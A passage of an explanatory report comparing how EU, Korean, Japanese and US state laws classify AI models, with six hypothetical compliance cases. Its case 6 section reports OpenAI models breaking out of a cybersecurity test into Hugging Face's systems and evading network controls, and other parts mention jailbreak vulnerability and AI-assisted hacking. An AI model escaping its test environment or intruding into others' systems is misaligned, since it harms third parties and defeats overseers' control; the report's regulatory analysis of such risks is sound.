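A threshold that only triggers a test can be much lower than one that triggers all the duties. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are both below the EU's threshold. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million with the chips and prices of the earlier examples. Twelve attempts on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would add about $2,000 in model usage. Staff, secure computers and new ranges cost far more, but those costs can be spread across many models.

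Some models would still escape regulation, because another company might make a weak model dangerous after its test by adding tools or training it further. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 would be just above 10^24 FLOP, but the law would cover it only if the tests included biology and the law was not limited to general-purpose models. The regulator would also need the power to order tests of models below the threshold when public results gave it reason to worry.

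### Limits that companies set for themselves

Some developers already classify their models by ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two ratings for hacking risk, High and Critical, according to SiliconANGLE, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

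In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and began to strengthen its safeguards. Acting before the rating is certain is sensible, because a developer that waited for certainty might already have released the model. AISI regards its December results as support for the Critical rating. Those results mainly concern the second condition, while Irregular's Elite challenges are closer to the first, which helps explain why the same model can look Critical in one test and fall short of that rating in another.

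The rating affected how OpenAI released the models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limits a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security professionals and monitors how they use it.

Limits that companies set for themselves can cover several harms and change faster than a law, but these companies also profit from releasing the models. Phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" leave them a lot of room for judgement. The American state laws make such limits partly binding on large frontier developers, but a company whose next model would exceed a limit can still raise that limit if it publishes and explains the change.

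## Japan's law without regulated classes

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no list of sensitive fields, no compute threshold and no capability test. Its definition covers almost any AI system, from a bank's credit scorer to a model that can break into networks, and companies have the same light duties for all of these systems. Any sorting by risk happens outside the act, in voluntary guidelines and in older laws on areas such as medicine and finance. This approach may change soon, because in November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would regulate providers of highly capable AI.

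### A definition that leaves almost nothing out

In Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" as two kinds of technology. The first is technology needed to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means. The second is technology for information-processing systems that use the first kind to turn an input into an output.

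Neither part of the definition mentions learning from data, autonomy, generality or size. The 10,000-number credit scorer, Kimi K2.5 and the protein model ESM3 all meet it. A hand-coded chess program from the 1980s arguably does too, whereas the EU excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

In Japan, this broad definition mainly sets the scope of government policy. Most of the act's articles set out tasks for the state, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and data sets, training specialists and writing a national plan. The same definition would be unworkable in a law that imposed strict duties on everything it covered.

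### The duty to cooperate

Only one of the five principles in Article 3 is mainly about harm. It warns that developing or using AI for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could make crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement easier, and it calls for transparency in response. The other four mostly concern research, competitiveness and international cooperation.

Article 7 sets out the responsibilities of businesses. It applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business in some other way. It therefore covers a bank that screens borrowers with an AI program it built itself, although a Korean bank in the same position might argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer.

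Japan's AI act places few duties on businesses. They should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The act does not define cooperation, and a company that refuses faces no penalty.

### What the state can do under Article 16

Article 16 gives the state its main power over companies. The government collects information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, and analyses cases where someone has infringed citizens' rights and interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method. Based on its findings, it gives companies, research institutes and others guidance, advice and information, "or take[s] other necessary measures".

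Article 16 does not mention violations or publishing companies' names, although Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* states that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. This is a possible use of the article, since officials could try to justify naming a company as a way of providing information or as another necessary measure. The same open wording would be a poor basis for a fine, which normally needs an explicit provision.

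The government has found the power too weak in practice. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the act, and its outline of 18 November acknowledges that some companies did not cooperate with Article 16 inquiries. The outline does not identify the companies or the subject of the inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Outline of AI act review limits penalties to ignoring reporting requirements or orders").

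Members of the working group had already raised a second weakness at their first meeting, on 28 October. One pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement has happened, and asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of one. Another thought that some disclosure might now have to be compulsory. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) ("AI act review considers safety duties and orders backed by penalties for high-performance AI"), from the same outlet, covers that discussion.

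### Guidelines and older laws do the sorting

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The government adopted them on 19 December 2025, and in them it asks companies to take measures in proportion to the risk. Each company judges the risk for itself. Korean companies carry out a similar review before offering a product in a listed field, but a Japanese company has no list to start from and takes on no legal duties if it decides the risk is high.

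The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry also publish more detailed guidelines for business. Since March 2026 these have covered AI agents and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). The next version is due in March 2027. The ministries propose that it set out separate precautions for developers, providers and users, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) ("Updated AI business guidelines next March"). The proposed precautions include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong.

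An expert group is turning the guidelines' list of AI risks into a classification. It met three times between August and October 2026, but officials have not published any of the papers they presented there (*AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), "AI risk review group moves towards a classification in three meetings"). Japan's voluntary guidelines may therefore classify AI risks before its law contains any classes.

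Binding rules come from laws about particular activities. A program that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need approval or certification before selling it. A bank answers to the financial regulator for its lending, whether a person or a program screens the applicants. These laws sort AI by use, much as the EU's list does, but different ministries enforce them and none was written as a list of sensitive AI systems.

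Legislators can also loosen the older laws to help AI developers. In July 2026 they passed amendments that ease limits on using personal data for AI development and strengthen safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). Once the amendments take effect, a company will be able to share personal data with another company without the person's consent if the data is used only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. Companies that break these conditions will face penalties. The government had not yet written the detailed enforcement rules when the amendments passed.

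A member of the working group pointed out that the main gap in relying on such laws is that they regulate activities close to the point of use, but not the development of a model or the experiments its developer runs on it. Japanese law can punish a person who uses the coding agent to break into a network, but it does not require the developer to find out beforehand whether the agent can do so.

### The Basic Plan and the most capable models

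The act also requires a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025 and revised it about six months later, as AI agents spread and models became better at hacking. Officials drafted the revision with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) repeatedly refers to "highly capable frontier AI", but its governance section does not define the term or attach a compute threshold or a test to it. The plan describes these models as a threat, because an agent could find weaknesses in a system and attack it without human help. It also calls for the government to use them defensively, to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems.

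Trade press reported in April 2026 that Japan would define a class of "high-impact" models, but the plan's section on governance contains none. The idea predates the act. In May 2024, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On approaches to AI regulation"), by the government's AI Strategy Team, had separate headings for developers of "high-impact, high-risk" AI and for companies that provide or use it. Legislators did not include that distinction in the act a year later.

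The plan assigns much of the work on capable models to Japan's AI Safety Institute, a counterpart of the British one. The institute is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, assess their hacking ability, and collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from around the world. The government promises to hire more technical staff for the institute and to pass its findings to the ministries that write the rules.

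But the act does not require developers to give the institute their models, before or after release. The institute can test open-weight models and public services on its own, but it needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model or to switch off a public one's safeguards.

### The case for having no classes

According to the Cabinet Office's page on the act, Japan needed the law because it had been slow to develop and use AI and because many of its people were worried about the risks. Officials wanted to encourage innovation and deal with risks at the same time. The revised plan adds that Japan's gap with faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. The wider gap is a reason for concern about growth, but it cannot show whether the approach works, because the act had been fully in force for only four months by the end of that year.

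Other good arguments for the approach do not depend on Japan's economic position. A company cannot escape the act by training a more efficient model, distilling a large one or describing its product differently. Officials investigating an incident do not first have to prove that the system belonged to a regulated class. Small companies save the cost of working out their legal status, a burden that had left many Korean start-ups unprepared. Ministries can revise guidelines every year, while the EU has spent much of 2026 deciding whether to change one number.

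Officials can respond only to incidents they know about, and developers do not have to report anything. The government may therefore learn of a stolen model or a failed safety test from the press, or not at all. Advice after the event may be enough when someone is wrongly refused a loan, but not when hospitals are attacked.

A voluntary system also puts companies that follow the guidelines at a disadvantage, because they pay for testing and security that competitors can skip. SB Intuitions, an AI subsidiary of SoftBank, raised a related concern, telling the working group that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if new rules did not cover services provided from abroad.

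The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, and not all of them defended the existing approach. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government supervision for frontier developers alone. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before release. It also wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, which would mean that the government still often learned of a dangerous model only after it had harmed someone.

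### A regulated class in the draft bill

The working group's officials proposed a way to add binding rules while keeping the general approach. They divided AI systems by whether they exceed a certain level of performance, and risks by whether they are among a few specific ones. Only systems above that level that pose one of the specific risks would need new binding rules. Guidelines and existing laws would continue to cover all other cases.

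The outline of 18 November lists the risks: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI behaving unexpectedly in a way that seriously disrupts society. The table compares that outline with the act in force.

| | AI Promotion Act today | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI services used in Japan "to a certain extent", including foreign ones |
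| Safety measures | Voluntary | Required |
| Reports to the government | Voluntary | Required after serious harm, and whenever the government asks |
| State's powers | Guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures" | Recommendations and binding orders as well |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or orders |

The penalties would be indirect, as in Korea. A provider that neglected its safety duties would be punished only if it then defied the authorities. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) or a year in prison, figures that were not in the outline of 18 November. A government panel approved the outline of a bill on 27 November, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament.

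The government has not decided how to measure performance. Officials showed the working group the training-compute thresholds used by the EU (10^25 operations) and the US (10^26). A member replied that the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall, so Japan should also classify models by measuring what they can do. The outline gives no figure and describes the class only as AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm. Under the outline, the government would consider exempting services that are low-risk by design, for instance because they are specialised. Officials would have to apply that exemption carefully to biology models, which can be both specialised and dangerous.

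The condition about use in Japan could create another gap, because a hacker abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses. The condition is meant to let foreign companies recognise that they have duties, and it is reasonable for a chatbot that mainly affects its own users. Open-weight models make the problem harder, because people can run them without a service provider. A member of the working group asked what the law should do when nobody knows who developed such a model.

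## Six test cases under all the laws

The duties that apply to an AI product depend mainly on how much compute its developer used for training, what the product is for, how much revenue the company has, and who can use the model. The six hypothetical cases below vary these facts. The table treats the three state laws as if all were already in force, and gives them one column because their definitions are nearly identical. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois act as modelled on similar bills in California and New York.

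| Case | EU | Korea | Japan | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed general-purpose model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, company with $10 billion in revenue | Model with systemic risk | Generative AI; high-performance AI if it meets the other conditions | Duty to cooperate | All duties |
| 2. The same model, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Model with systemic risk | As in case 1 | Duty to cooperate | Basic duties only |
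| 3. Open-weight model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, strong at hacking | Ordinary general-purpose model unless the Commission designates it | Generative AI, with duties for companies that offer services built on it | Duty to cooperate | None |
| 4. Hospital triage agent that a small firm builds on model 1 | High-risk AI system if it triages emergency patients | High-impact AI, very likely; also generative AI | Duty to cooperate; possibly medical-device law | None for the firm |
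| 5. Protein-design model, 10^24 FLOP | Probably no class | Arguably generative AI | Duty to cooperate | None |
| 6. Model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP that only its developer uses | Depends on the internal use | Probably none yet | Duty to cooperate | Several duties, most of them only for large developers |

Four of the cases have rough real-life counterparts. Published figures are not enough to identify a start-up like the one in case 2 or a triage product built on a model of known size.

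| Case | Closest real model | Training compute | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate |
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Above 10^26, or 6.4 × 10^25 | CSIS's count; an earlier Epoch estimate |
| 3 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Epoch estimate |
| 5 | Largest version of ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Figure in Qureshi and colleagues, probably for this version |
| 6 | An internal OpenAI research model | "Comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" | OpenAI's description |

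### Case 1: a large company's closed model

Most of this case depends on training compute. The model was trained with 20 times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and twice the Korean and American thresholds. Its developer's revenue is also 20 times the threshold for a large frontier developer, so all the state duties apply.

In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission, give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. It could still argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. But the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 20 times the threshold starts with a weak argument.

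The main doubt is in Korea, because its law also sets conditions on technology and risk. A new model of this size would probably meet both.

Both estimates for GPT-4.5 put it in the EU's upper tier, but only CSIS's count makes it a frontier model in the American states.

A model's release date also affects which rules apply. OpenAI and xAI released GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 before August 2025, so the EU gives the companies until August 2027 to comply. Both models also came out before California's law took effect. That law requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so neither model needed one in its original form.

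### Case 2: the same model from a start-up

Under the revenue test, the start-up has only the basic duties in the state laws, such as reporting critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment.

With the chips and prices of the earlier examples, the final training run would cost about $278 million, more than five times the start-up's yearly revenue, so the start-up would need rich investors. If a large company bought control, it would become an affiliate. The start-up would then probably count as a large frontier developer immediately, because the test includes affiliates' revenue from the previous year.

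The start-up's revenue does not affect how the EU classifies its model. According to the European Commission, the AI Act lets small companies use simplified documentation and quality management for high-risk systems, but these concessions remove none of the duties for models with systemic risk. The highest possible fine is €15 million, roughly a third of what the start-up earns in a year.

Korea's class for high-performance AI has no revenue test either. A foreign start-up without a Korean office would also have to appoint a representative in Korea if its AI services earned more than 10 billion won (about $7 million at the exchange rate used for the Korean fines), which a company with $50 million in revenue could easily do.

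### Case 3: a cheap open model that is good at hacking

The model's training compute is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the American states' threshold, so no state duties apply, however well it can break into networks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) raises a similar problem with DeepSeek's models. They are below the state threshold, but CAISI found them far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training).

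Illinois encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models. California has the same provision, and New York left it out, as Gluck notes. A company that has trained only small models is not a frontier developer, so it is not even encouraged to report.

In the EU, the model is general-purpose because it generates language and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. Uploading it to a public repository that people in the EU can use counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer is Chinese and charges nothing. Unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, the open-source exemptions apply if its licence is open enough.

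A licence that bans commercial use or requires large customers to buy a separate licence would not qualify for the exemptions. But the European Commission allows proportionate safety terms, so the developer can forbid cyberattacks and keep the exemptions. It would then need only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Neither requirement addresses hacking, and a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore the licence.

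Korea's transparency duties would apply to a company that offers a service built on the model. Japan's planned class for highly capable AI might eventually include the model, depending on how officials measure performance.

Authorities already see attackers using models of this kind. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

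This is good evidence that criminals find cheap open models useful, but weaker evidence about compute thresholds, because the attackers also used resold access, possibly to models above the thresholds. Kimi K2.5 matches this case only in size. The better evidence on hacking concerns GLM-5.2, whose training compute is unknown.

### Case 4: a triage agent built on model 1

The agent's use determines how this case is classified. The EU's domain list includes emergency patient triage, so an agent that ranks patients in an emergency department is a high-risk AI system. The small firm is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. The company that trained model 1 still has separate duties for the model.

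The firm is unlikely to qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, pointing a person to relevant data can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role". Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but an agent that judges how ill each patient is does profile them, because it evaluates their health.

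An agent that only arranges routine appointments would not match the triage entry, but it might still be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed outside assessment. According to Mayer Brown, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices but not to machinery. The rules for medical devices start on 2 August 2028, eight months after those for the domain list. A triage agent could be high-risk by both routes, so a cautious firm would prepare for the earlier date.

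If the agent talks to patients, the firm is already required to design it to tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's final transparency guidelines of July 2026 add that an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Here that would presumably be the hospital.

Building on model 1 does not normally make the firm its provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the firm could fine-tune the model with up to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute, without becoming a provider.

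The exception would be a model that its developer supplied only outside the EU and clearly barred from the EU market. If the firm built its agent on such a model and sold the agent to a hospital in France, the European Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. A small company with one hospital product could then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train.

In Korea, the agent is very likely high-impact, because health care is a listed field and a wrong ranking can kill someone. Human review could change that, since it can take some systems out of the class, but staff in a crowded emergency department may have too little time for a serious review. The agent might also count as high-performance AI, because Korea's compute threshold applies to systems. It is unclear how the firm and the model's developer would then divide the safety duties.

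The firm has no duties under the state laws because it has not trained a frontier model. The developer of model 1 must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which could include a ban on medical use. In Japan, the firm would have to check whether the agent counts as a medical device.

### Case 5: a protein-design model

This case depends on whether the model is general-purpose. It was trained with ten times the compute that the EU guidelines associate with general-purpose models but, like ESM3, it produces protein sequences instead of language.

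The European Commission counts computer code as "text" but does not mention protein sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters. These sequences probably do not count, because a user cannot communicate or reason with a string of amino acids. A protein model that also answered questions in English would be harder to classify.

A model that does not generate language can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. The developer of a protein model could argue that designing enzymes, antibodies and vaccines is one kind of task. Someone who wanted to regulate the model could answer that these are distinct tasks with different dangers. The Commission's exclusion of weather models of the same size supports the developer's argument.

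The AI Act's exclusion for purely scientific research might cover a protein model even if the Commission found it to be a general-purpose model. The exclusion would be less certain to apply if the model's developer sold access to drug manufacturers that used it to develop products.

The model fails the state test because its compute is a hundredth of the threshold and it is not designed for general output, as a foundation model must be. Korea's broad definition of generative AI arguably includes proteins, so a company that offered the model there might have to label the sequences as AI-generated. The label would not show whether a sequence was dangerous.

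### Case 6: a model that never leaves the company

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) said one of them was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was the main cause.

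Laws whose duties begin only when a model is sold or released can miss one like this. The table shows when duties would begin for the model in case 6, assuming its developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Law | During training | During internal use | On release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, if the developer plans to put the model on the EU market | All duties for models with systemic risk if the use counts as placing it on the market | All duties for models with systemic risk |
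| Korea, AI Basic Act | Probably none | Probably none | Transparency duties; safety duties if it is high-performance AI |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Duty to cooperate | Duty to cooperate | Duty to cooperate |
| California, S.B. 53 | Safety framework; staff protection; truthful statements | The same, plus incident reports and summaries of any risk assessments | The same, plus a transparency report |
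| New York and Illinois | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; Illinois frameworks from 2028; no staff protection in New York | As in California, plus the disclosure statement | As in California, plus the disclosure statement |

The EU's answer is the most disputed. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying sees this as a structural gap, because the models that got out of control in the summer of 2026 were still in testing.

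However, the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. A company that used the model to answer its European customers' questions would probably be covered, because the service would depend on the model. A company that used it to screen applicants for a job in Dublin would probably be covered too, because this would affect the applicants' rights.

Using the model to write code for its successor is harder to classify. If the company could not have built the next product without the model, this use might be essential to that product. But it is also development work, which the definition excludes. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal models and tests them against objections, including the exception for scientific research. Andrš considers the question especially important now that AI companies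 use their own models to develop new ones.

On 29 August 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. According to Zhang, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the first request reportedly concerned systemic risk. These companies also sell models in Europe, so the requests do not show whether the law covers an internal model on its own.

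The Commission's guidelines treat the start of the main training run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle, and the Commission expects the provider to assess risks from then on. A developer that trained a model for internal use and later decided to sell it might have no record of those assessments.

The New York and Illinois laws apply at the earliest stage, because a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement even to develop a frontier model there. The statement mostly identifies the company and its owners, so the state learns who is training large models but not what those models can do.

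Under the state laws, giving a model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer can let independent testers examine the model without having to publish a transparency report. This rule is sensible because a duty to publish might discourage outside testing.

The duty to report incidents may also leave out the early part of a model's training. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, an incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The model in case 6 passes that figure a third of the way through its training. If someone stole it before then, the developer could argue that it was not yet a frontier model.

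An incident like OpenAI's might not be reportable under these laws even if it happened after training. A loss of control that injures nobody does not count, and evading network controls may not amount to deceiving the developer. The EU's broader reporting duty would apply only if EU law covered the internal model.

In Korea, a company that keeps its model to itself probably has no duties yet, because it does not provide the model to anyone. Japan's duty to cooperate starts earlier because it applies to anyone who intends to develop AI for business. The bill Japan outlined in November would do little to change this, since it concerns AI services that people use in Japan.

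### Common mistakes in classification

Confusing a model with a system can lead a company to the wrong set of duties. Even the law firm Mayer Brown mixes the terms, describing the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as covering "general purpose AI systems". It also dates them to July 2026 instead of 2025. In case 4, the small firm might assume that its triage agent falls into the same class as model 1 and that it must therefore search for systemic risks. Assuming that the model developer's compliance covers the agent would be more dangerous, because the firm has to meet the high-risk requirements itself.

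The EU's rules for general-purpose models also apply to models below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider of a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, as well as technical documentation if the model is not open-source. The provider of the model in case 3 has duties for the same reason.

People also misread the American revenue test as an exemption for small companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that California requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents, but the duty applies to every frontier developer. Gluck makes the opposite mistake and suggests that every frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, though only large ones must. The start-up in case 2 could rely on Singer and Phillips-Robins and fail to report an incident, or rely on Gluck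 and do work that the law does not require. Because only large developers face civil penalties, the missed report might go unnoticed for a long time.

Finally, a product can belong to more than one class. Suppose the company in case 1 builds its model into a chatbot and advertises it for every kind of office work. In the EU, the model has systemic risk, and the Commission's draft guidelines could make the chatbot a high-risk system. The chatbot must also tell people that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. In Korea, the same product could be generative, high-impact and high-performance at once, and its developer would then have to meet the duties of all three classes.
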